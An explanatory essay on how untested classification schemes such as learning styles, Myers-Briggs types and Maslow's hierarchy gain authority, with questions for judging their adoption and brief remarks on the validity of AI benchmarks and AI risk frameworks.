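# How Unvalidated Taxonomies Gain Authority, and What This Means for AI Risk Frameworks

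## What a classification claims and how such claims are tested

A taxonomy sorts things into named categories. Doctors sort deaths by cause, the Myers-Briggs questionnaire sorts people into personality types, Maslow's hierarchy ranks human needs in levels, and the AI company Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Taxonomies save time and give people a shared vocabulary. Some also gain authority, meaning that people use or cite them without checking, before anyone has shown that the categories are real, repeatable or useful. Such a taxonomy is unvalidated, meaning untested or weakly tested, but it may still turn out to be right.

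Learning styles are popular despite a lack of good evidence. Teachers who follow the idea give students a questionnaire, assign each student a style such as visual, auditory or kinesthetic (learning by doing), and match their teaching to the style. More than 70 rival schemes exist. In *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth* (2020), researchers at Swansea University Medical School combined 37 survey samples covering 15,405 educators in 18 countries and found that 89.1% believed in matching. The researchers saw no sign of the belief declining, although reviewers had reported since 2004 that they could find no evidence for it. The 89.1% figure is uncertain because most of the surveys used small convenience samples. The usual question about matching also reads much like a separate question about whether students have preferences, so some teachers may have meant to agree only that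 students have preferences.

If the categories are a good guide to teaching, visual learners should learn more from pictures and auditory learners more from speech, a pattern statisticians call a crossover. Without it, teachers have little reason to sort students, because one kind of lesson may work better for everybody. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, looked for the crossover in 21 studies with 1,712 participants. Matching lessons to learning styles did help on average, by about 0.31 of a standard deviation, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.57. But only 26% of the learning measures showed a benefit for at least two styles, and only five of the studies met the review's quality standards. The researchers judged the benefit too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

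The idea of learning styles survives partly because its defenders mean different things by it. Richard Felder, who devised one of the well-known schemes, conceded in 2020 that no rigorous research supports matching teaching to students' styles. He kept the labels but said he now thinks of styles as common patterns of preference, which is a weaker claim.

### The kinds of claim a taxonomy can carry

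The strongest claim a classification can make is that its categories are distinct, with real gaps between them. Blood groups have such gaps, but height is continuous, so anyone who wants a category of "tall" people must choose a cut-off. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed taxometric analysis, a family of statistical methods for telling categories from continua. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains that a true category has distinct boundaries, while a continuum needs a conventional threshold. Meehl wanted psychiatrists to revise their diagnoses using such analysis rather than by committee. *Person, Population, Mechanism* quotes this view and criticizes psychologists for building too many typologies on weak grounds. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and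 language disorders in *Categories or dimensions?* and noted that researchers had made only limited use of the method on such conditions.

People may also claim that the categories cover the whole field and that each item belongs in only one of them. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes an ideal classification as one with consistent sorting principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage. No working system Bowker and Star had examined met these requirements, and they doubted that any could. The International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to record illness and death, mixes at least four sorting principles. In that respect it resembles a naming scheme, like the street names of Paris, which commemorate battles, plants and politicians without following a single plan. A naming scheme can be useful, but a tidy list of categories doesn't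 show that nothing important has been left out.

Stage models add a claim about order. In *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008) describe the stages by which people come to take a health precaution, such as testing their home for radon, from never having heard of the hazard to acting and keeping the action up. They write that a stage theorist must define the stages and hold that people usually pass through them in sequence, though people may move quickly or slip back. People at the same stage must also face similar obstacles, and people at different stages must face different ones. If the same advice moved everybody forward, sorting people by stage would be pointless. Weinstein and colleagues also warn researchers never to average the stage numbers, because the numbers give only an order and the distances between stages may differ greatly.

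A classification may instead claim to predict outcomes. A clinician who labels a prisoner "high risk" is making a forecast, which may be accurate even though risk is continuous and someone chose the cutoff between "moderate" and "high".

Finally, a taxonomy may be only a convention, a dividing line that people choose for coordination without claiming that it marks a natural gap. A voting age of 18 is a convention, so showing that judgment doesn't arrive suddenly at 18 would not refute it. People must still be able to apply a convention consistently, and it should lead to better decisions than some other line would. Confusion starts when people adopt a line for convenience and later reason from it as though it had been discovered.

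### Reliability and three types of validity

The standard a scheme has to meet therefore depends on how people use it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts how psychologists once called a test itself valid or invalid, but now attach validity to the interpretation and use of its scores. A set of categories may likewise be good enough for starting a conversation but unfit for deciding who gets a job.

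Reliability is how far repeated or independent classifications of the same thing agree. Two teachers who separately give an essay the same grade are grading reliably. In the textbook chapter *Key Takeaways and Exercises*, Kelemen and colleagues distinguish agreement over time, across the items of a test, and between scorers.

Construct validity is how well a scheme captures the property it is meant to capture. An arithmetic exam made up of wordy problems has poor construct validity if slow readers fail it despite being good at arithmetic. The term comes from a committee of American psychologists in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic explanation of it. Construct validity becomes an issue whenever no outside measure fully defines the property, so investigators must rely on a pattern of indirect evidence. Cronbach and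 Meehl imagined a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores should rise and fall with friends' ratings of tenseness and with scores on an established anxiety scale. They should not track social class or career aims, since that would suggest the test was measuring ambition instead. Failed predictions matter as much as successful ones because they can rule out rival explanations of what the scores mean.

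Predictive validity is how well a classification forecasts an outcome that matters. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a worker's score on a block manipulation test may forecast something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in the skill itself. The employer can check whether the score forecasts that outcome without a theory of why it does.

A scheme has face validity when it looks right to the people who use it, but this is not evidence that it is right. A column of mercury, for example, does not look like a measure of how hot something is. People came to accept it because its readings broadly matched what they felt, different observers got the same reading, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands with heat. Learning styles look right to almost any teacher who has watched a class, but they lack this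 kind of support.

People often mistake reliability for validity, which is much harder to achieve. 1cademy's *Example of Reliability Without Validity* takes an example from a psychology textbook, in which self-esteem is measured by the length of the index finger. The result would be almost the same every week but would have nothing to do with self-esteem. Taxonomies can have the same problem. Two assessors with a detailed scoring guide may agree on every case and still be sorting by something other than the property the category is named for. Agreement is still necessary, because a category can hardly predict anything if assessors cannot agree on which cases belong to it.

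### Why young fields are exposed

A new field has no agreed measure against which to check a new scheme. Cronbach and Meehl described how researchers can start with a rough criterion, find a measure that agrees with it but behaves more regularly, and gradually come to trust that measure more. Binet's intelligence scale, for example, was first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Researchers can therefore reasonably start with an untested scheme, but it becomes a problem if they never test it. The incentive to test it weakens once everyone has the vocabulary they wanted.

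AI evaluation is still near this starting point. Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as indirect measures of abstract constructs "for which no definite metric exists". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says construct validity has received limited attention in the field, and counts predicting performance in real use among the checks a sound evaluation needs.

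People want shared terms before there is evidence to support them, and officials who must decide something soon will use the categories available. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, note that homicides by psychiatric patients, attempted terrorist attacks and school shootings fuelled the use of tools that sort people by their risk of violence. Testing those tools was slow. In the samples that Singh and colleagues pooled, researchers had followed people for an average of about four and a half years to learn who offended. Testing is harder still for AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, the policies they publish on severe AI risks. These frameworks concern disasters that the developers hope to prevent, and a year without a disaster may mean that the categories worked or that no danger was near.

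### The five adoption questions

If nobody has validated a taxonomy, the history of its adoption can at least show how much weight to give its popularity. Five questions help trace that history. The answers cannot show whether the taxonomy is correct, since one that spread before it was tested may still do well when tested.

1. Did people use the scheme widely before anyone tested it? If they did, its early popularity cannot reflect its test results. Among the risk tools in use at criminal sentencing, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found two with no eligible validation study and two more that only their own developers had validated.

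2. Did its caveats drop out as people retold it? Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two figures on irrigation through more than 3,000 documents and found that only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support held original data. Some writers had turned "approximately 70%" into a flat 70%. Others had added hedges that their sources lacked, and this happened almost as often, so the only safe course is to compare the retelling with the original. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) documents a similar conversion of hypothesis into fact across 242 papers on a claim about a muscle disease.

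3. Who gains from its use, and who did the testing? When designers tested their own violence risk tools, Singh and colleagues found, the odds that a tool flagged an eventual offender were about six times the odds that it flagged a non-offender. When independent researchers did the testing, the ratio was about three. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest. This does not prove bad faith, as designers may simply apply their tools more carefully. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* makes a similar allowance for the TRAP-18, a commercial tool whose lead developer co-wrote most of its validation studies and may receive royalties, but still calls for independent replication.

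4. Has anyone written it into contracts, standards or law? Once that happens, people use the scheme because they must, and their use of it says little about whether they believe in it. Bowker and Star point out that legal bodies often enforce standards, that changing a standard can be difficult and expensive, and that no natural law makes the best one win. They also pass on an observation about psychiatrists, who increasingly use the language of the American diagnostic manual with each other and with their accounting departments, although they frequently do not believe in its categories.

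5. What happened when contrary evidence came? Users may revise the scheme, drop it, narrow the claim as Felder did, or carry on. Newton, Najabat-Lattif and colleagues (2021), in *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education*, found that 91% of 112 recent research papers on learning styles in the health professions still took the usefulness of the styles as their premise. Teachers proved easier to move: in the studies that *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth* reviewed, belief fell by an average of 37% after somebody explained the evidence to them. Holding on to a scheme in the face of a contrary report is not always wrong. If three teachers complain that a child with an IQ of 135 is stupid, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, psychologists do not conclude that the test has failed. In their view the test had by then earned more trust than the teachers' judgments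 that once vouched for it. People who defend an unvalidated taxonomy in the same way are drawing on a record that it does not have.

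## Myers-Briggs and the cutting of a continuous scale into types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types, each with a four-letter name such as ISTJ or ENFP. The scores behind the letters hold up reasonably well when researchers test them, but the types, which are what most people remember, do much worse.

Katharine Briggs, an American writer with a degree in agriculture, developed a scheme of personality types around the time of the First World War, largely by reading biographies. When *Psychological Types*, by the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, came out in English in 1923, she decided his scheme resembled hers but was better developed, and dropped her own. Jung held that people lean toward the outer world or the inner one (extraversion or introversion), take in information through the senses or through hunches (sensing or intuition),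 and decide by logic or by values (thinking or feeling). Briggs and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, added a fourth pair, judging or perceiving, to separate people who like matters settled from those who like to keep their options open.

The first version of the questionnaire dates from 1943. The Myers-Briggs Company, its publisher, says in a 2018 white paper that Myers tested successive versions on more than 5,000 medical students and 10,000 nurses. The Educational Testing Service, a major American test publisher, issued it for research in 1962. The Myers-Briggs Company, then called Consulting Psychologists Press, began publishing it for practical use in 1975.

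### From answers to four letters

Each question offers a choice between answers from opposite ends of one of the four scales. *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory* (Hicks, 1984) describes how the version then in use was scored. The scorer added up the weighted answers for each end of a scale, subtracted the smaller total from the larger, doubled the difference and added one. Someone with 14 points for introversion and 11 for extraversion got I7, and someone with 24 and 3 got I43, but both had an I in their type. Scorers broke ties in favor of introversion, intuition and perceiving, and on the remaining scale in favor of thinking for men and feeling for women.

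Researchers can also put everyone on a single scale centered on 100, where I7 becomes 107 and I43 becomes 143. The letter shows only which side of 100 a person falls on. *Typological Approaches to Personality*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, illustrates the problem with an imaginary friendliness test that divides people into two types between 11 and 12. Bob, who scores 11, and Ming, who scores 13, are assigned different types, while Jose, who scores 16, and Julia, who scores 23, are assigned the same type although their scores are much further apart.

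The publisher has since changed the statistics, and the 2018 version uses latent class analysis, which estimates how likely a person is to belong to each of a fixed number of groups. An analyst who sets the number at two will get two groups from almost any set of answers, so scoring people this way does not show that the groups exist.

### One hump or two

If people came in two types, each type's scores would cluster around its own average. A chart of everyone's scores would show two humps, and the cut would go in the dip between them. If the scores form a single bell curve, a cut in the middle falls where scores are most common.

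Some groups' Myers-Briggs score distributions had shown two or more humps. In *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, a study for the Educational Testing Service, Lord (1958) devised a statistical test of whether chance could account for them. In a large sample of undergraduates, he could not reject the hypothesis of a single hump on any of the four scales. EBSCO's reference article *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* reports that several other studies have found roughly normal distributions.

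A single hump in the scores does not rule types out. Two equally common groups with bell-shaped scores produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so types that are closer together could produce a single hump. But a cut halfway between groups that close would put at least 16% of people on the wrong side. If the same were true of all four scales, at most about half of people would get the correct four letters, so the questionnaire would be a poor way to identify a person's type even if the types exist.

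Hicks thought that requiring two humps was too strict a test for psychological data. He preferred to check whether something outside the questionnaire changes abruptly at the cut, and his results are some of the best evidence for the types. He gave the questionnaire to 104 employees of a rural school system in the American South and asked how many books they read in a year. From the strongest preference for sensing to the mildest, the group averages were 7, 6 and 8 books. From the mildest preference for intuition to the strongest, they were 28, 37 and 39. The jump from 8 to 28 at the midpoint was the only significant difference between neighboring groups. Library records fit the pattern, with 40% of the mildest sensing group holding a card, compared with 82% of the mildest intuitive group.

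Such a jump would be unexpected if the scale were simply continuous. The sample was small, though, and the volunteers had heard Hicks describe the theory before they took part. Hicks also suspected that the effect would be smaller in a place that offered more activities besides reading. Earlier researchers had found jumps for some scales and outcomes and smooth relationships for others. Type theory also predicts that the letters interact, so that being an introverted thinker has effects beyond those of introversion and thinking added together. Hicks found only weak signs of this, and they depended on the method of analysis. He concluded that users needed to find more jumps, on all four scales, before they could fully justify talking about types.

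### What the cut does to repeat results

Suppose people take the questionnaire twice, and their two scores on a scale have a correlation of r, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut is at the median, the chance that a person keeps the same letter is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from treating the second score as a blend of the first score and independent noise. A plot of the first score against the noise is a round cloud of points. Two lines through its center mark where the first and second letters change. The cosine of the angle between the lines is r, and the people who change letter are those in the wedges between them. Half of people change letter when r = 0, where the lines cross at right angles, and nobody does when r = 1, where the lines coincide.

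At a retest correlation of 0.8, which is respectable for a personality scale, the chance of keeping a letter is about 0.80. If the scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters, and therefore the same type, is 0.80 to the fourth power, or about 40%. Another 41% of people change exactly one letter. A 2017 meta-analysis pooled three retest studies and found correlations of 0.75 or higher on three scales and 0.61 on thinking-feeling. If the correlation on those three scales is 0.75, the chance of keeping a letter is 0.77 on each of them and 0.71 on thinking-feeling, so about 32% of people keep their type. This figure is rough because the studies differed a good deal and most of the evidence came from people of college age.

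Many people get a different type when they retake the Myers-Briggs. Critics usually quote the psychologist David Pittenger, who wrote in 1993 that as many as half of people change type within about five weeks. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, on a recruiters' website, is one of many sources that repeat his figure. In a white paper, The Myers-Briggs Company traces the figure to a 1979 study of a form that nobody has used for decades, and objects that 65% of people kept all four letters over four weeks on the 1998 version. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the company's own FAQ page reports that only about 50% of people keep their type when they retake the 2018 version up to 15 weeks later. EBSCO cites a 1996 study in which 50% of people kept their type when retested within nine months, and 36% did after longer.

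The retest correlations for the 2018 version run from 0.81 to 0.86, and the formula turns them into 43%, a little below the half that the company observed. The assumptions probably explain much of the gap. The score curves tend to be flatter than a bell curve, as Hicks noted, which leaves fewer people near the cut. A cut away from the median also raises agreement, because most people then fall on the same side both times. The assumption of independence matters less: the correlations among the four letters were small, between −0.2 and 0.18, in *How good is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator for predicting leadership-related behaviors?*

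The company answers that random sorting would reproduce a type only one time in 16, that 90% of people match on at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one for which the person's preference was least clear. It also says that nobody judges other personality tests by whether they reproduce a whole profile. This is a fair point, since five scales with retest correlations of 0.8, each cut at the median, would give only about 32% of people the same five-part profile twice. Cutting any good scale has this effect, and a person who knows only the letters cannot tell which of them came from scores near the cut.

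### The Big Five and the prediction of work

Most academic psychologists prefer the Big Five model of personality. Researchers collected the words people use to describe each other, looked at which words tended to go together, and arrived at five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Each person gets a score on every trait instead of being assigned a type.

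The Myers-Briggs scales correlate with four of the Big Five traits. The company pooled seven samples, with 2,243 people in total, and corrected for measurement error. It found correlations of 0.79 between the two measures of extraversion, 0.65 between intuition and openness, 0.53 between judging and conscientiousness, and 0.42 between feeling and agreeableness. No Myers-Briggs scale corresponds to neuroticism, though introverts score somewhat higher on it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Skeptical ‘Deep Dive’ on the Myers-Briggs Test*, the psychologist Dan McAdams says extraversion is a real trait, backed by 70 years of research, but is continuous, like height.

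Some researchers have also looked for types in Big Five scores. In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Gerlach and colleagues reported four clusters of people across four large data sets. Other researchers replied in a commentary that the analysis could not rule out a continuum. Even if the four clusters are real, they would not validate Jung's types or the sixteen that Briggs and Myers made from them.

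Cutting a scale also weakens its predictions. When a bell-shaped score is cut at the median, its correlation with any outcome that rises steadily with the score falls to about 80% of what it was. Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka, who work on a website that offers free personality tests, gave 559 Americans a Big Five test and a Myers-Briggs-style test of their own design. They then tried to predict about 40 facts about each person's life, such as exercise habits, number of close friends and satisfaction with life. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction, the four letters averaged 0.11 and the same four scales, uncut, averaged 0.15. The Big Five averaged 0.23, or 0.18 without neuroticism. Star signs predicted nothing, and adding the Myers-Briggs-style scores to the Big Five did not improve its predictions.

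The company wrote to complain that the study had not used the real MBTI, which does limit what the study shows about the commercial product. The home-made test agreed only moderately with the types people remembered from earlier tests, with an average correlation of 0.36 per letter. However, the effect of cutting a continuous scale into types does not depend on who wrote the questions, and the measured drop from 0.15 to 0.11 is close to the drop expected mathematically.

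The company concedes that there is no evidence that some types succeed more than others in particular careers. It has better evidence that type is related to which jobs people choose. ISTJs, for example, are overrepresented in accounting, although almost every occupation includes all 16 types. A review that the company cites found no clear link between type and overall job satisfaction, but found signs that people whose type is rare in their occupation are less satisfied and more inclined to leave.

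### Defending the scales and defending the types

The company and the foundation that owns the trademark argue that critics are judging a sorting tool by the standards of a measuring tool. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* describes the dispute as one between type theory and trait theory. Yet most of the evidence the two organizations present concerns the scales. Internal consistency of around 0.90, retest correlations above 0.80 and correlations with the Big Five all come from continuous scores, and they would look the same if types did not exist. The white paper even offers such correlations as proof that the pairs are not artificial, but a correlation with a continuous trait does not show that people fall into two separate groups.

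The company defends types mainly by analogy with handedness. Most people use both hands but prefer one, it says, and it would be silly to call them all ambidextrous. The analogy is a reasonable way to explain what a preference is, but few people are unsure which hand they write with, whereas a great many score near the middle of the Myers-Briggs scales and get a different letter when they retake the test. The white paper also mentions pregnancy tests, which sort people into two groups. Unlike a personality type, the result of a pregnancy test can be checked against an independent outcome.

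Two studies that the company cites come closer to testing types. In one, 1,886 people who had taken the questionnaire rated how well several type descriptions fitted them. On average, people of each of the 16 types rated their own type's description highest. In the other, students rated imaginary managers of each type, and the researchers compared these ratings with colleagues' ratings of 4,450 real managers. The two sets of ratings agreed when the types matched and diverged when the types were opposite. Both results support the questionnaire, but in the first study, ratings for 13 of the types rose with each additional letter that a description shared with the person's own type. Four separate continuous traits would also produce this pattern.

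### Why the types spread

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, gave each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. Every student received the same sketch, taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book, yet they rated its accuracy at an average of about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists use the term Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, for people's tendency to accept vague, mostly flattering descriptions as specific to them.

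The 1,886 ratings show that Myers-Briggs descriptions are not all interchangeable in this way. Someone who has ticked a preference for lively company will recognize a description of an outgoing person. But the Barnum effect can still raise people's confidence in whichever description they get, and kind wording helps, since "thinking" sounds better than "low in agreeableness". When Ferretti and colleagues showed 236 people reports on their own personalities, 10% disagreed that the Myers-Briggs-style report made them feel good about their personality, compared with 19% for the Big Five report. Differences in how accurate or interesting people found the reports were too small to be statistically reliable. The company replied that the researchers had written those reports themselves, and that its own reports also cover weaknesses.

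Satisfied users then recommend the types to others. In one company survey of about 1,500 people who had received a proper interpretation of their results, 96% said they would recommend the questionnaire. The company counts such "perceived value" as a form of validity, but it is closer to face validity, and Forer's students would also have rated his sketch highly.

Certification gives the types a professional standing that a magazine quiz lacks. Only certified practitioners may administer the official questionnaire to others, though people can also take it on the company's website. Practitioners receive the manual and lead a session in which clients read about their type and choose the one that fits best. People who have paid for training have a reason to believe in it, and their clients see a qualified professional rather than an untested scheme. The procedure also shields the types from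 doubt. Clients who disagree with the result can choose another type, and the company says that people who feel "put into a box" have often not had their results skillfully interpreted. It also tells people who are sure of their type that they need not retake the questionnaire, so they may never find out whether they would get the same letters.

Enthusiasts also had their own literature. The in-house *Journal of Psychological Type* ran from 1975 to 2015, and the foundation has since published an annual digest of research. Such outlets can print unwelcome results, and the 1979 retest study that critics often quote appeared in the journal *Research in Psychological Type*. But a long list of papers impresses people who will never read them. Most managers cannot easily judge a test's validity, and *Trust in Name Brand Assessments* (Lake, Carlson and colleagues, 2019) describes how they can rely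 on a well-known brand name instead.

By 2018, according to the company, 88 of the 100 largest American companies on *Fortune* magazine's list had used the questionnaire within the previous five years. Free imitations have spread the letters further. 16Personalities' *Free personality test* promises a "freakishly accurate" description in ten minutes, and *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* reports that in 2017 Britain's university admissions service offered applicants a quiz evidently based on a short form of the MBTI. In China, some employers now include personality tests in routine hiring. In *E人”比“I人”在找工作时更占优势？*, 孟 (2026) collected answers for the newspaper *China Youth Daily* on whether "E people" have an edge over "I people" in finding work. One contributor, a self-described I who works in human resources, replied that preparation and ability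 matter more than the label.

### The adoption questions applied to Myers-Briggs

The types became popular after research had produced an unfavorable result on a central claim. Lord's study came 17 years before Consulting Psychologists Press took up the questionnaire for practical use. *Unresolved Issues in the Dimensionality of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Harvey, Murry and Stamoulis, 1995) noted that organizations used it widely, although few researchers had examined whether it measures four separate things. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 193 studies of the 1998 version. Of these, 178 reported how many people fell into each type. Internal consistency was good, but only ten studies reported it. The reviewers found no retest studies outside the manual, though the foundation says they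 missed several from the early 2000s.

Proponents and critics of the Myers-Briggs both dropped caveats from their sources. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator®* quotes Jung as saying that some people are influenced about equally from within and from without, but the questionnaire has no letter for them. Jung also compared his categories to the points of a compass, arbitrary but indispensable, which comes close to calling them a convention. Critics changed Pittenger's "as many as 50 percent" to 50% and left out the age of the data.

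The company sells the questionnaire and training, and it produced much of the favorable evidence, including the comparison with the Big Five. The person who wrote its white paper runs certification courses. Ferretti and colleagues also have a stake, since they offer a rival test, though it is free. The review by Erford and colleagues broadly supports the company, at least on the quality of the scales.

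Law and regulation played little part in the spread of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Employers chose to use it, and those who screen applicants with it break the publisher's rules. The Myers & Briggs Foundation calls the practice unethical, and the publisher points out that applicants could easily fake their answers.

The publisher responded to criticism by replacing weak questions, changing the scoring and adding 20 finer facets of personality. It also added an index of how clear each preference is, from slight to very clear, which restores some of the information lost by cutting the scale, but it kept the 16 types. Its white paper now describes the questionnaire as "descriptive, not predictive", while its FAQ page still lists better school grades and better communication among the outcomes it has been shown to predict.

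## How Maslow's theory became a pyramid, and how citation hardens a claim

Nobody controls Maslow's hierarchy of needs the way one company controls the official Myers-Briggs questionnaire, so everyone who retold it was free to change it. Most people know the hierarchy as a pyramid with five layers. Bodily needs such as food are at the bottom, then safety, love, esteem and, at the top, self-actualization, which means becoming everything one is capable of becoming. The American psychologist Abraham Maslow published the theory in a 1943 paper that had no pyramid. In that paper he rejected the idea that a person must complete one level before starting the next, though people often read the pyramid that way.

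### What Maslow claimed in 1943

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) proposed that some needs take priority over others. A person who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will probably want food most. Once that person eats regularly, safety becomes the main concern, then love, then esteem. Even people who have all of these will often grow restless unless they are doing what they are fitted for, such as making music if they are musicians. Maslow drew the theory mainly from clinical experience. He admitted that sound data were scarce and presented the theory as a framework for future research, which would have to confirm it.

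He then loosened the order considerably. Most of the people he had worked with seemed to have the needs in roughly this sequence, but he listed several kinds of exception:

- Some people seem to put self-esteem before love, though Maslow suspected that they wanted esteem in order to be loved.
- Some creative people create even though their basic needs are unmet.
- Long unemployment can lower people's hopes for good, so that they ask for nothing beyond enough food.
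- People who went without love as infants may lose the desire for it.
- People who have never gone hungry may undervalue food and give up a job to keep their self-respect, though six months of hunger may change their minds.
- Martyrs give up everything for an ideal.

Maslow added that his theory was about what people want, and that people do not always act on their wants.

He also warned against thinking that one need must be fully satisfied before the next appears. He illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might be 85% satisfied in bodily needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualization. He wrote that new needs emerge gradually and that most actions serve several needs at once. He claimed only that his list was closer to universal than the surface desires that differ between cultures. He tentatively proposed desires to know and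 to understand, which have no layer in the usual pyramid.

### From a journal article to a pyramid

*Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* (Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard, 2019) traces how Maslow's theory changed as it passed into management. Its central figure is Douglas McGregor, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used the hierarchy to develop his contrast between managers who think employees need close control (Theory X) and managers who trust them to direct themselves (Theory Y). In a 1957 speech at MIT, McGregor credited Maslow and warned that, for lack of time, he would overgeneralize and ignore important qualifications. A version of the speech later appeared in a magazine sent to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association. The published version left out both the warning and Maslow's name, for reasons Bridgman and colleagues could not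 discover.

McGregor's 1960 book, *The Human Side of Enterprise*, became one of the most influential works in its field. He explained the hierarchy without naming Maslow, whose book appears only in a reference list at the end of a chapter. He also wrote that once people have satisfied their lower needs, those needs no longer exist for practical purposes. Bridgman and colleagues attribute this idea to McGregor rather than to Maslow, but Maslow had written in his 1943 paper that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want". McGregor's mistake was to repeat the idea without the qualifications Maslow gave later in the paper.

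The names of the upper three needs changed over time, which helps show whose version later writers copied. The labels below come from the comparison by Bridgman and colleagues, which also includes textbooks from 2014 and 2015.

| Level | Maslow, 1943 | McGregor, 1957 and 1960 | McDermid, 1960 | Recent textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | love | social | social | social |
| Fourth | esteem | ego | esteem | esteem |
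| Fifth | self-actualization | self-fulfillment | self-realization | self-actualization |

One of these textbooks cites Maslow's book as its source, but Maslow did not call the third need "social" in the 1943 paper or in any edition of the book. The term probably came from McGregor.

Keith Davis, a management scholar, drew the needs as a staircase in a 1957 textbook, with the steps numbered in order of priority and a man in a business suit raising a flag at the top. Maslow's theory was about everybody, but Davis's drawing made it look like a theory about careers. The earliest pyramid that Bridgman and colleagues could find is in "How Money Motivates Men", a 1960 article by Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist. McDermid used the label "self-realization", as Davis had, which suggests he had seen the staircase. He advised managers to work out their employees' needs and adjust pay packages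 accordingly, to get "maximum motivation at lowest cost".

The pyramid's horizontal lines removed what was left of Maslow's idea that needs overlap, because they make it hard to see how a person could be on all five layers at once. McDermid's purpose was also far from that of Maslow, who complained in 1965 that organization theorists were using his ideas to pursue short-term profits. But managers wanted simple models, and a year before McDermid, Robert Burns had offered them one made up of security, opportunity, acceptance and recognition, whose initials spell "soar".

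Writers commonly described Maslow's hierarchy as a ladder until the 1980s, by which time a new generation of diagram-filled management textbooks had made the pyramid standard. Many textbooks restored Maslow's name and the term "self-actualization" but not his exceptions. They then criticized him for assuming that people pursue one need at a time and that everyone has the same needs in the same order.

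Bridgman and colleagues think the pyramid shape explains much of the theory's success, because it looks complete, solid and exact. They concede that this is difficult to prove. No one can rerun the history of management with a different diagram to test it. Other schemes are now drawn as pyramids too, including the risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act.

The origin of the pyramid is not entirely settled either. The researchers explained in Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?* that they had searched Maslow's published work, diaries and archived papers. But their interviewer, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, said that a former student at Brooklyn College remembered Maslow showing a slide of the pyramid in class. Maslow had left Brooklyn for Brandeis University by the time McGregor gave his speech, so if the memory is accurate, Maslow was using a pyramid before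 Davis or McDermid published their drawings. A secondhand memory from decades later is weak evidence against an archive search, but a slide could easily have gone missing. Either way, Maslow was clear in print about how rigid he thought the order was.

### How the theory has fared in tests

Researchers can test several parts of the theory separately. If there are five distinct needs, people's answers to questions about their needs should fall into five groups. If unmet basic needs dominate, people who lack safety should care more about safety than about esteem. If satisfying one need leads to the next, people followed over time should start to care more about love once they feel safe.

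Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the evidence for Maslow's hierarchy in 1976. They found only partial support for it in ten studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, and three that asked people to rank their needs. Studies of people at a single point in time gave no clear evidence that unmet needs dominate, except in the case of self-actualization. Studies that followed people over time did not show that satisfying one need brings on the next. Wahba and Bridwell concluded that Maslow's was "almost a nontestable theory" because he had defined his ideas so loosely.

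The exceptions that textbooks left out help make Maslow's original theory hard to test. Maslow accounted for apparent counterexamples, such as a martyr who starves for a cause, by arguing that people whose needs were well satisfied in childhood can tolerate deprivation later. A hungry man who chooses to paint does not refute the theory either, because he may still want food more, and the theory does not predict that he will act on that want. McGregor's simpler version is less faithful to Maslow but easier to refute. A fair test of the original would need a way to measure wants separately from actions and a prediction of how often exceptions should occur.

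Later research has supported Maslow's list of needs more than the order he put them in. In 2011 the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a study of 123 countries using the Gallup World Poll. According to the University of Illinois, the poll asked people between 2005 and 2010 about money, food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, self-direction, mastery and their emotions. They found that in every region of the world, people whose needs were met reported greater well-being. Basic needs were most strongly linked to how people rated their lives overall, while social needs and respect were most strongly linked to positive feelings.

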